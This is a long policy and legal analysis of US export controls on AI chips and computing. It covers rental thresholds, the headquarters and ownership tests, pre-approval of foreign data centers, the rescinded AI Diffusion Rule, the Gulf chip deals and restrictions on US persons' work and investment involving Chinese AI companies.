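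TPP also measures speed, not total computing. A lab that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold, at about 11.1 million TPP, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it, even though the first lab gets more than 300 times as much computing. A lab could therefore train a sizable model below the threshold, but training would take longer and the lab could not rent more chips from the same linked system. It might be able to rent another 700 from an unrelated operator, but training one model across two unconnected data centers is much harder than using one.

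Whether an operator exceeds the threshold can also depend on whether it counts customers separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe access by "companies". An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s, would be well below the threshold if it counted them separately but above it if it added them together, which is the cautious choice. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the aggregation method as important subjects for public comments.

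### Were earlier rentals legal?

In the remote access rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of data center deployments that had served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". The legal status matters to operators because General Prohibition Ten could bar them from running chips they know arrived in violation of the EAR.

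The operators' best evidence is BIS's two cloud opinions. According to Wiley, until the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. A company that relied on BIS's advice has good reason to object if BIS later treats the same conduct as illegal.

The 2023 headquarters test applies when chips are "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If a Malaysian operator bought an entire cluster to serve one Chinese customer, under a contract signed before the chips arrived, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer even though the operator owned them. This argument has some force for a dedicated cluster, but much less when an operator bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese customer.

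BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". An extension would have been unnecessary if the existing controls already covered large-scale renting. BIS also gives operators 90 days to seek a license and threatens future restrictions if they do not get one, which is easier to explain if it regarded at least some of the existing services as lawful. Neither point protects an operator that lied to its supplier about who would use the chips.

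### Why buyers in five countries need a license

The November rule requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company is involved. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are unusually likely to reach buyers who could not have bought them directly. Singapore responded that it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

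The exemption for US-headquartered buyers depends on monthly reports, according to Stan. Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must submit them, so the chip supplier is responsible, not the American buyer.

When a Japanese cloud company builds a data center in Malaysia, its supplier needs a license to ship chips there, although it could normally ship the same chips to the company's data center in Osaka without one. An American cloud company's supplier doesn't need a license to ship them to Malaysia. The headquarters test therefore gives American companies a commercial advantage over companies from US allies as well as over Malaysian ones.

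There may be a security reason to favor American companies. The United States has a home state's legal powers over an American parent company, but it can only threaten to cut off supplies to a Malaysian-owned operator with no American business. This does not explain why a Japanese company would be a greater risk in Malaysia than an American one, since Japan has its own export controls and cooperates closely with Washington.

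### The Affiliates Rule and 50% ownership

BIS has also tried a test based on ownership. The Entity List names particular organizations, and BIS traditionally treated a subsidiary of a listed company as a separate organization unless the list named it too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too. This helps explain why the list contains so many Huawei affiliates.

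The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, would automatically apply a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company that it owns at least 50%, directly or through other companies. Shares held by different listed owners are added together. If one listed company owns 30% of a Singaporean firm and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply because listed companies own 55% in total. The same rule applies to owners on BIS's list of military end users and to some owners under US financial sanctions.

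The rule was in force for about six weeks. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS has not repealed the rule, so the 50% test will apply again after that date unless the agency acts. For now, a seller still has to check whether a subsidiary is itself on the list, and separately whether the headquarters test covers it.

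### Ownership, control and headquarters compared

The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule overlap only partly. The headquarters test restricts only certain advanced chips, but it covers every company based in a D:5 country or Macau, even those on no US list. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions on listed organizations, wherever they are, to the companies they own. Most Chinese AI labs are not on the Entity List, so only the headquarters test matters for them.

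A third possible test is control, meaning who can direct the company's decisions through shares, board seats, contracts or loans. Under the remote access rule, suppliers must look into control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau as part of their due diligence, but the license requirement depends on headquarters.

The differences show up in companies with unusual structures:

| Company | 50% ownership by listed firms | Headquarters | Control |
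|---|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese cloud company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company based in Singapore, with two unrelated listed Chinese firms owning 30% and 25% | Covered | Probably not covered, if neither is its ultimate parent | Depends on how they vote |
| Company based in Singapore, with a Chinese firm owning 40% and appointing most of the board | Not covered | Unclear, because the Chinese firm may or may not count as a parent | Covered |
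| Company based in Beijing, unlisted and mostly owned by American and European funds | Not covered | Covered | Depends on who runs it |

Ownership has the advantage that a seller can calculate it from a shareholder register, and banks already do something similar for financial sanctions. But a sharp limit is easy to avoid, because a listed company can sell 1% of a half-owned subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep running it as before. Ownership is also a poor guide for a company such as the one in Beijing, whose shareholders may be mostly foreign even though its managers, researchers and main market are in China.

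A test based on control would handle both cases better, but outsiders can rarely verify who controls a company. A Taiwanese server maker cannot reliably find out whether a shareholder agreement gives a Chinese investor a veto over the buyer's budget. If BIS based its license requirement on control, cautious sellers might refuse any buyer with a Chinese investor, and careless sellers could say they had not known who controlled the buyer.

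Where a company is headquartered is usually easier to check than who controls it, and harder to change than a shareholding. A shell company registered in Singapore still meets the headquarters test if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The test is weakest when a company really moves. If the founders of a Chinese lab create a new parent in Singapore, move the management there and leave no Chinese company above it, the test may stop applying even if many of the researchers remain in China. The seller then has to judge whether the move is genuine, with little evidence beyond corporate filings and the buyer's own answers.

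## How does pre-approval of foreign data centers work?

Under a validated end user (VEU) program, a foreign company lets US officials examine its business in advance, and sellers can then ship chips to it without applying for a license each time. By offering buyers this benefit, the government can learn far more about them than a seller can.

### What each side gets

BIS first offered VEU status to companies in China and India, mostly for ordinary industrial sites. An older BIS guide, *Validated End-User Program*, explains that any exporter can ship approved items to a company with this status as soon as the company orders them. The company also doesn't have to worry that BIS will refuse a license halfway through a project. This certainty is valuable to data center operators because they have to pay for land, buildings and power long before the chips arrive.

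In return, the United States gets conditions that apply inside another country. It has no general power to inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi or read its customer list, but the operator can agree to allow both. The operator agrees voluntarily but under some pressure, since the alternative is to apply for individual licenses that BIS may refuse. A failed VEU application creates no new license requirement, and the company can still apply for individual licenses.

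BIS can offer pre-approval only where it requires a license. If it drops the license requirement for an item in a country, the validated end-user (VEU) conditions attached to that item lapse. An operator in Denmark that can already buy AI chips without a license, for example, has no reason to accept American inspections.

### The October 2024 program

BIS extended the program to data centers on October 2, 2024, in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The expanded program covered every country where the most powerful AI chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. The Gulf states were the obvious candidates. Operators could apply for themselves, or an exporter could apply for them. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it probably had a few large operators in mind.

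The End-User Review Committee decides which companies get pre-approval. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes other agencies have seats. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one.

Applicants had to give the committee a detailed picture of the business, including:

- current and potential customers, unless the law forbade the operator to name them
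- dealings with organizations on US restricted lists
- how much computing power each type of use would need
- physical security, cybersecurity and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
- the network's design, its service providers and the operator's other suppliers

The customer list is probably the hardest of these to hand over. Cloud companies compete for the same large customers, and a foreign ministry or bank may not want the US government to know where it keeps its data.

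G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was already preparing for this kind of scrutiny. According to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*, published in September 2024, the company monitored its data centers for changes in computing use that might mean a customer was training a dangerously large model, and had hired US Defense Department contractors to look for weaknesses in its defenses.

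An approved operator would receive a letter listing the items it could buy and the conditions on them. BIS's examples of possible conditions included keeping out anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List and limiting how much computing power the operator could provide to "entities or countries of concern". BIS had no general rule against large-scale rentals to Chinese labs in 2024, but it could restrict them at an approved data center because the operator had agreed to the limit. Two years later, the remote access rule imposed a similar limit without requiring anyone's agreement.

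Operators also had to report to BIS twice a year on which chips they had received, how they were using their computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. They had to let US officials review their records on site. They could move chips between their own approved locations in the country but could not pass them to another company there.

### What the host government had to promise

A host government can undermine an operator's promise to admit inspectors by refusing them visas or forbidding the company to share its records. The committee therefore considered whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology, as well as the country's own export controls.

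BIS was inconsistent about whether these assurances were compulsory. In the rule's introduction, it told interested companies that their government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments. In its press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it said only that the program "may include" assurances from the host government. In practice, a company whose government would not cooperate had little chance of approval, because the State Department was one of the agencies that had to agree.

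### Universal and national approvals

The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this single program in January 2025, 15 weeks after it began. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could get AI chips almost freely. Macau and the D:5 countries remained under the existing strict controls. Buyers in all other countries needed a license for large purchases, and BIS capped the computing power each of these countries could receive from 2025 to 2027.

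Companies could get more than these limits allowed by becoming validated end users. BIS offered two kinds of approval, depending on where the company had its headquarters:

| | Universal approval | National approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters** | The United States or one of the 18 partners | Any other country outside D:5 and Macau |
| **Where it applied** | Any country outside D:5 and Macau | One country |
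| **Limit** | A share of the company's own computing power | A fixed amount for each company in each country |
| **Host government** | BIS could withdraw a country if its government ended an arrangement with Washington | Needed an arrangement with Washington before BIS could approve the company |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the national limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips per company through 2027. That was far more than the roughly 1,700 chips a year that a company without VEU status could buy under a license exception. BIS set the national limits about one generation behind what it thought a company would need to train the most advanced models.

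Holders of either approval had to follow long and sometimes very specific guidelines, which BIS published as *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Data centers had to meet security standards based on those for sensitive US government cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either roving guards or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes.

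Other conditions applied to more than the data center itself. An Emirati operator, its parent and its subsidiaries would have had to follow US restrictions on outbound investment as if they were US persons. The operator would also have had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips from companies headquartered in China. Every operator needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but the guidelines did not explain how a company could do this if the host government's police tried to seize them.

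### One million chips under the caps

The location limits in the universal approval were the most direct US attempt to control where American companies keep their computing power. A company with this approval could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

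Suppose an American cloud company and a Japanese one each own a million identical AI chips and hold universal approvals:

| Where the chips are | American company | Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the United States and the 18 partners** | At most 250,000 | At most 250,000 |
| **In any one country outside that group, such as the UAE** | At most 70,000 | At most 70,000 |
| **Outside the United States** | At most 500,000 | No separate limit |

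An American company with one million chips could put 70,000 each in the UAE, India and Brazil and 40,000 in Malaysia, which would use up the 25% it could place outside partner countries. It could put another 250,000 in partner countries such as Norway and Japan, but would have to keep the remaining 500,000 in the United States. A Japanese company with the same number of chips would have to keep 750,000 within the partner group, but it could put all or none of those in the United States. The United States therefore restricted its own companies more tightly than their foreign competitors.

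Because the caps were percentages, a company could expand abroad only if it also grew elsewhere. To have 140,000 chips in the UAE, the American company would need two million in total. An American company at the 50% limit would have to add at least one chip at home for every identical chip it added abroad.

The caps limited total processing performance (TPP), not the number of chips. If half of the million chips were Nvidia H100s and half were the newer B200s, their combined TPP would be about 25.9 billion. The 7% limit would then allow about 115,000 H100s or about 50,000 B200s in the UAE. A company could keep more chips abroad by sending its older ones there and using the newest at home.

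The caps had two significant gaps. First, they counted only the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so an American AI lab that rented all its chips could train most of its models abroad without exceeding a cap of its own, although its cloud provider might be subject to one. Second, the caps were a condition of universal approval, which was optional. An American company that wanted to build only in partner countries could use the rule's license exception for those countries and avoid the 50% limit.

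BIS added a separate restriction on training the most advanced models. An approved company needed permission to train a model above the rule's threshold outside the partner group, even if the company was well below its caps. The rule also limited where it could store the weights of such models.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, after protests from the chip industry and several foreign governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so no American company had to move chips to meet the caps.

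BIS then left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO concluded on May 12, 2026 that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not done so.

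The GAO distinguished between declining to pursue particular violations and suspending a regulation for everyone. Its decision did not make BIS start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but Pillsbury warned that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that had relied on the 2025 announcement had a good argument that punishing it would be unfair, but no regulation protected it.

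The remote access rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. BIS described this as removing the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by" the earlier rule. Those changes included the caps, so BIS no longer tries to set the share of computing power that American companies must keep in the United States. The companies still need licenses to send AI chips to some countries.

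### Does the 2024 program survive?

The original data center program probably survives. It predates the AI Diffusion Rule, which only amended it, and Pillsbury had expected a formal rescission to restore the regulations in place just before that rule. If that happened, the single program from October 2024 is back, without the caps or the division into universal and national approvals. It would also be more useful, because AI chip exports to Malaysia, Brazil and the three other countries that BIS added in November now require licenses.

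This is an inference, because BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the data center program, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS as removing only "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. An operator in Malaysia should ask BIS which version applies before preparing an application.

BIS does not appear to have approved any data center under either version. It promised to list each approved site by name and location in the EAR, so any approval would have been public. Applicants had little time to use either version, because BIS rewrote the original program after only a few months and announced four months later that it would abandon the new one.

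Companies used ordinary licenses instead of pre-approval. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft got Nvidia chips into the UAE this way in 2025. G42, which had spent years reassuring Washington, was still waiting for approval when Microsoft received its own.

### Chip factories in China lose their status

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean makers of memory chips, run factories in China that depend on American equipment. Both had approval under the older VEU program, which let them keep bringing in controlled tools without individual licenses after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking in China.

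BIS withdrew this status in 2025 through *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, effective at the end of the year. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, lost its status for a factory in Nanjing at the same time. The United States later gave the companies licenses for 2026 so the factories could keep running, but their owners now needed U.S. permission every year.

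The companies still had their headquarters outside China and were not Chinese-owned, but American policy on chipmaking in China had changed after they spent billions of dollars on factories they could not move. The data center program carried the same risk, since BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval.

If its approval were revoked, a data center would still have its chips, so it would not shut down immediately. But the operator would have trouble replacing or adding to them, and AI chips become outdated within a few years. A bank financing the project would have to consider that risk, even if the operator had complied with every condition.

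### The Gulf chip deals

The second Trump administration has preferred to negotiate large chip sales directly with governments and companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical account from Fudan University in China. Such approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

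The UAE's agreement with the United States largely resembles the validated end-user (VEU) programs, since the UAE accepted American security and compliance conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment. The main difference is that the UAE also committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, including in energy and AI. The United States never asked host countries for investment under the VEU programs, and such investment does not help keep chips from reaching China.

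Direct deals with governments have some advantages over VEU approvals. A government can promise things a company cannot, such as access for inspectors or help tracing missing chips, and it has more to lose if it breaks its word. But the VEU criteria were public and applied to every candidate, so an operator in Kenya could read them and work out what it had to do. It would learn much less from the Gulf deals, because it could not tell how much of the outcome depended on security and how much on investment or diplomacy.

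BIS considered turning this approach into a general rule. According to Fudan University's account of press reports, a draft from early 2026 divided purchases by size:

- **Fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips:** the buyer could use a simplified process.
- **More than 1,000:** the buyer would probably need approval in advance, before anyone applied for an export license.
- **More than 200,000 for one company:** the host government would have to give security assurances, and the recipient would have to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

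The draft would have applied worldwide, including to US allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said it could help control the spread of the technology but worried that the Trump administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security. The White House distanced itself from the draft, and the government withdrew it on March 13, 2026.

### The American AI Exports Program

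Three days later, the Commerce Department invited American companies to submit proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025. The program promotes exports and sets no new limits on them. It asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data center equipment, AI models, cybersecurity and applications.

Fudan University describes the program's two types of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover the whole package and be ready to sell it repeatedly in different countries. An "on-demand" consortium forms to pursue one opportunity, such as a hospital network that needs AI software and servers, and supplies only what that project needs. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the consortia in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy. Companies had 90 days from April 1, 2026, to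 submit proposals.

Unlike VEU status, which approves buyers, the program selects sellers. The 2025 executive order requires the sellers' packages to comply with US export controls, so a selected consortium that wants to build in Saudi Arabia still needs permission to ship the chips. The consortium can expect political support for its application, but the program doesn't give the Saudi buyer standing approval.

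The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the share of their computing power that many American companies could put abroad. The government now invites them to build more there, and it has no cap to stop them if the best sites and cheapest electricity are outside the United States.

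## What can the United States forbid its own citizens and companies to do abroad?

Some US rules apply to US persons themselves, even when they work abroad with foreign hardware that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover. These rules are much narrower than the controls on chips. They cover certain weapons, military intelligence, advanced chipmaking and some investments, and contain no general ban on helping a foreign company build AI models.

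### What section 744.6 means by "support"

The main rule is section 744.6 of the EAR. In the version of August 13, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids US persons to support any of the following without a license:

- nuclear explosive devices, in most countries
- missiles, in a group of countries that includes China
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere
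- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, outside a group of partner countries
- military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran

"Support" includes shipping a foreign item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one, knowing it will go to one of these uses, or helping someone else do so. Its broadest category is performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of the uses.

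The shipping provisions apply only to items that are *not* subject to the EAR, since other provisions already cover the rest. An American broker in Singapore needs a license to arrange the shipment of a Korean-made server to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even though the server contains no US technology and is outside the EAR. The employment provision applies even when no item is involved, so an American who teaches the agency's analysts to fine-tune a language model also needs a license.

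The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its power to restrict what US persons do abroad from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control their activities connected with listed weapons and foreign military intelligence services. BIS added these controls to the Export Administration Regulations in a January 2021 rule.

"Military intelligence" here means only the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces. In December 2022, Congress widened the act to cover foreign military and security services in general, and in July 2024 BIS proposed matching rules. The August 2026 text still covers only military intelligence, and BIS mentions no change to that in its summary of the November 2026 rule. An American who writes scheduling software for a Chinese army supply unit therefore probably does not break section 744.6, although the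 State Department's arms regulations may forbid the work.

An individual can apply for a license to do a job, using the same online system as a company that wants to ship a machine, but the chances of approval are poor. BIS denies applications for work that would make a material contribution to the listed weapons, and it presumes denial for applications involving military intelligence.

### The October 2022 limits on chipmaking

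Advanced chips are not on the 2018 act's list of activities, so BIS used a different provision, which lets it "inform" US persons that they need a license for activities that could support a listed use. BIS normally uses this power to warn a particular company. In October 2022, it informed every US person that work for China's advanced chip factories could support weapons of mass destruction. The connection to weapons is loose, because the rule can also cover a factory that makes phone processors.

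BIS announced the limits on October 7, and they took effect on October 12, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The controls on AI chips in the same rule took effect nine days later. Without a license, US persons could no longer ship, help to ship or service foreign-made items used to develop or produce chips at certain factories in China. The factories were those making:

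- logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 or more layers

The rule closed a gap in the equipment controls. A Chinese factory that could not buy an American machine might buy a Japanese one and hire Americans to install it. Gordon (2022) wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives at Chinese technology companies and might force some to choose between their citizenship and their job.

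### How companies and staff responded

Many companies stopped more work than the rule required. Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its US employees to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. The freeze applied to US citizens, green-card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States.

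The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began or prepared to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, had told its American engineers in China to stop research and development immediately. Naura does not run the kind of factory that the rule described, so it may have been cautious too.

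Lawyers told Whalen that companies often suspend trade broadly after new US restrictions and resume some of it once they understand the rules, so the first weeks are a poor measure of the lasting effect. But restrictions on people can work quickly, as those weeks show, because a company can recall a technician in a day and a factory may have no one else who can repair the machine.

Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that the US-person rule would freeze China's chipmaking and degrade it over time. That depends on how hard the Americans are to replace. A Dutch or Korean engineer with the same training can do the same work, and the rule does not cover engineers who are not US persons.

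### How BIS narrowed the rule

On October 28, 16 days after the limits took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that they were narrower than many companies had feared. According to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the limits applied to US persons who authorized a shipment to an advanced factory, delivered the items or serviced them there. They did not apply to clerical work, or to development and production work not directly related to providing or servicing specific items.

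On this reading, an American executive at a Chinese chipmaker needs a license to approve the delivery of a Japanese machine, and an American who repairs the machine needs one too. An American who designs circuits at the same company probably does not. The narrower reading applied only to chipmaking and left the ban on supporting weapons and military intelligence as broad as before.

In October 2023, BIS wrote much of this into section 744.6. It also exempted individual US persons from the license requirement if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which contain close US partners, unless a company based in Macau or a D:5 country owns most of the employer. The rule now depends heavily on who the employer is. An American servicing a machine at an advanced Chinese factory needs a US-person license if employed by Naura, but not if employed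 by ASML.

The exclusion makes sense if BIS trusts the Dutch government to control ASML. But it covers only individuals. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a license to ship a foreign-made machine to such a factory, even if its employees don't need one.

### Training AI models for Chinese companies

In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how its existing controls applied to AI training. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) gives three examples of activities that may need a license. One is shipping chips to a data center company, and another is putting chips the company already has to a new use. The third is work by US persons that may assist the training of AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

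The sentence introducing the examples limits them to cases in which someone knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without this limit, the third example would cover almost every American who works for a Chinese AI lab. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also applies the limit to all three examples.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 Nvidia H100s, just below the threshold in the remote access rule, from an American cloud provider in Malaysia. Three people work on the account: an American sales manager in Singapore, an Indian engineer in Seattle and a Malaysian technician at the site. The sales manager is a US person because of her citizenship, and the engineer is one because he is in the United States. If they learn that the customer is training a model for Chinese military intelligence, both must stop unless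 BIS gives them a license. If the engineer moved back to Bangalore, he would no longer be a US person unless he had a green card or US citizenship.

The Malaysian technician is not a US person, but the chips are subject to the EAR. If he knows that someone has supplied them in violation of the rules, General Prohibition Ten may forbid him to service them.

BIS did not tell cloud staff how far they must investigate a customer's model. Mayer Brown (2025) concluded that BIS now expected more due diligence from service providers as well as exporters. Companies may not "self-blind" by avoiding information that would reveal a violation. Cassidy Levy Kent lists warning signs from guidance issued at the same time, such as a customer that is evasive about its parent company or has no apparent need for so much computing power.

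These signs are more useful for finding a front company than for judging what a model is for, because a general language model looks the same during training whether its developer will sell it to schools or to an army. The policy statement makes this judgment harder by shifting between two phrases. It says someone may need a license when a model "will be used" for a forbidden purpose, but its warning that BIS may put foreign companies on the Entity List even if they have broken no rule refers to models that "could support" such a purpose.

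The three examples concern only training. Running a finished model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would still count as support, because section 744.6 covers any service that may assist the agency.

The remote access rule has since made military purpose less important for large rentals, because it can apply even if the Chinese customer's work is entirely civilian. The policy statement still matters for smaller rentals and for people who provide only their labor.

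### Foreign branches and foreign subsidiaries

A foreign branch of a US company counts as a US person because it is legally part of that company. If a Delaware corporation opens a branch in Frankfurt, section 744.6 binds the branch, but not a separately incorporated German subsidiary, even one the corporation wholly owns.

A company could use this difference to avoid the rule only if it kept the work well separated. The American parent would itself be providing support if it knowingly financed a forbidden project or lent staff to it. Any Americans at the German subsidiary would still be bound by the rule as US persons. The subsidiary would also need hardware that is not subject to the EAR, which is hard to find for AI work because the foreign direct product rule covers almost all advanced chips.

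The United States has closed this gap in its sanctions on Cuba, which date from the 1960s. They apply to any company that Americans own or control, wherever it is incorporated, so a Canadian subsidiary of an American company is itself subject to the embargo.

The sanctions on Iran have covered foreign subsidiaries since 2012, as Congress required. They apply if a US person holds at least half of the subsidiary's shares, holds a majority of its board seats or otherwise controls its decisions. The subsidiary must not knowingly do business with Iran that its American parent could not do. If it does, the parent pays the civil penalty, so the government doesn't have to collect from a company whose money and managers are all abroad.

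The Treasury Department can also relax such a rule for subsidiaries alone. From 2016 to 2018, under the Iran nuclear agreement, it let foreign subsidiaries do much of the business with Iran that their American parents still could not do.

| Rule | Foreign branch of a US company | Foreign subsidiary that a US company controls |
|---|---|---|
| EAR section 744.6 | Covered | Not covered |
| Cuba sanctions | Covered | Covered |
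| Iran sanctions | Covered | Covered, with civil penalties for the US parent |
| Outbound investment rules | Covered | The US parent must try to prevent forbidden investments |

The EAR use a broader definition of a US company in their antiboycott provisions, which restrict cooperation with certain foreign boycotts and cover foreign subsidiaries under American control. BIS would probably need a new law to use that definition in section 744.6, because the 2018 act defines a US company for these purposes as one organized under US law. Congress could use the Iran law as a model if it wants to bind the foreign subsidiaries of American AI companies.

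### Investment in Chinese AI companies

Money was not covered by the chip controls. Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury Department's outbound investment rules have restricted US persons' investments in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain chips, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the rules depend partly on the purpose of the company's system and partly on the number of computing operations used to train it:

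| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment of the US investment |
|---|---|
| A system exclusively designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| A system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| A less powerful system trained with more than 10²³ operations | The investor must notify Treasury |
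| A less powerful system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | The investor must notify Treasury |

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about three days to perform 10²³ operations and nearly ten months to perform 10²⁵. The notification threshold of 10²³ therefore covers many ordinary AI companies, while the ban at 10²⁵ covers those that train large models.

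The rules also apply to some projects that American companies build for themselves. An American lab that sets up a new company in Shanghai to train a model using more than 10²⁵ computational operations is making a prohibited investment. The rules normally don't cover the same project in Dubai, because the UAE is not a country of concern.

Treasury regulates foreign subsidiaries through their US parents. A "controlled foreign entity" is, broadly, a foreign company in which a US person holds more than half the votes, or a fund that a US person manages. The US parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making an investment that the parent could not make, and it must notify Treasury of the entity's less sensitive investments. Reasonable steps can include training, internal controls and using the parent's voting rights. A parent that has taken all reasonable steps may be in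 compliance even if the subsidiary invests anyway, so the duty is weaker than the one in the Iran sanctions.

The rules also cover individuals. An American partner at a Singaporean fund may not use her authority there to direct an investment that the rules bar her from making herself. If she takes no part in the decision, she complies with the rules and the fund can still invest.

The outbound investment program originally rested on a 2023 executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. In December 2025, Congress wrote it into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense law. The act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries of concern, and added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies. Treasury has 450 days from enactment, until March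 2027, to issue regulations, and its existing rules apply until it replaces them.

### Sharing knowledge with foreign colleagues

A company can make a deemed export by showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States. The EAR apply the same idea abroad. If a company in Singapore shows a South Korean employee technology that is subject to the EAR, this can be a deemed reexport to South Korea.

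In its October 2022 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the new regional stability controls on advanced chips did not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. Other controls on the same technology still required a license for people from Iran, North Korea and Syria. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore work with some technology that her employer needed a license to send to China. Her employer could still need a license to share other chip technology with her under older controls.

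BIS also accepted that a foreign employee who had lawfully received technology before the new controls did not need a license to retain that knowledge, but the employer might need one before sharing anything new. If the employee later returned to Shanghai and taught the controlled technology to colleagues, that would be an actual transfer to China, which the exception does not cover.

Much of what AI researchers know is outside these controls. Published papers and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR. Unpublished training methods from an American lab often are, but few entries on the Commerce Control List describe them, so exporting them to China may not require a license. Exports to recipients on the Entity List are an exception. BIS added the Beijing AI lab Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and its listing requires a license even for technology that would not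 otherwise need one.

### The short-lived control on model weights

Model weights contain much of the value of a lab's work in a form that anyone with enough computing power can use. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule's entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training a model of that size would take 10,000 H100s about ten months at 40% of their peak speed.

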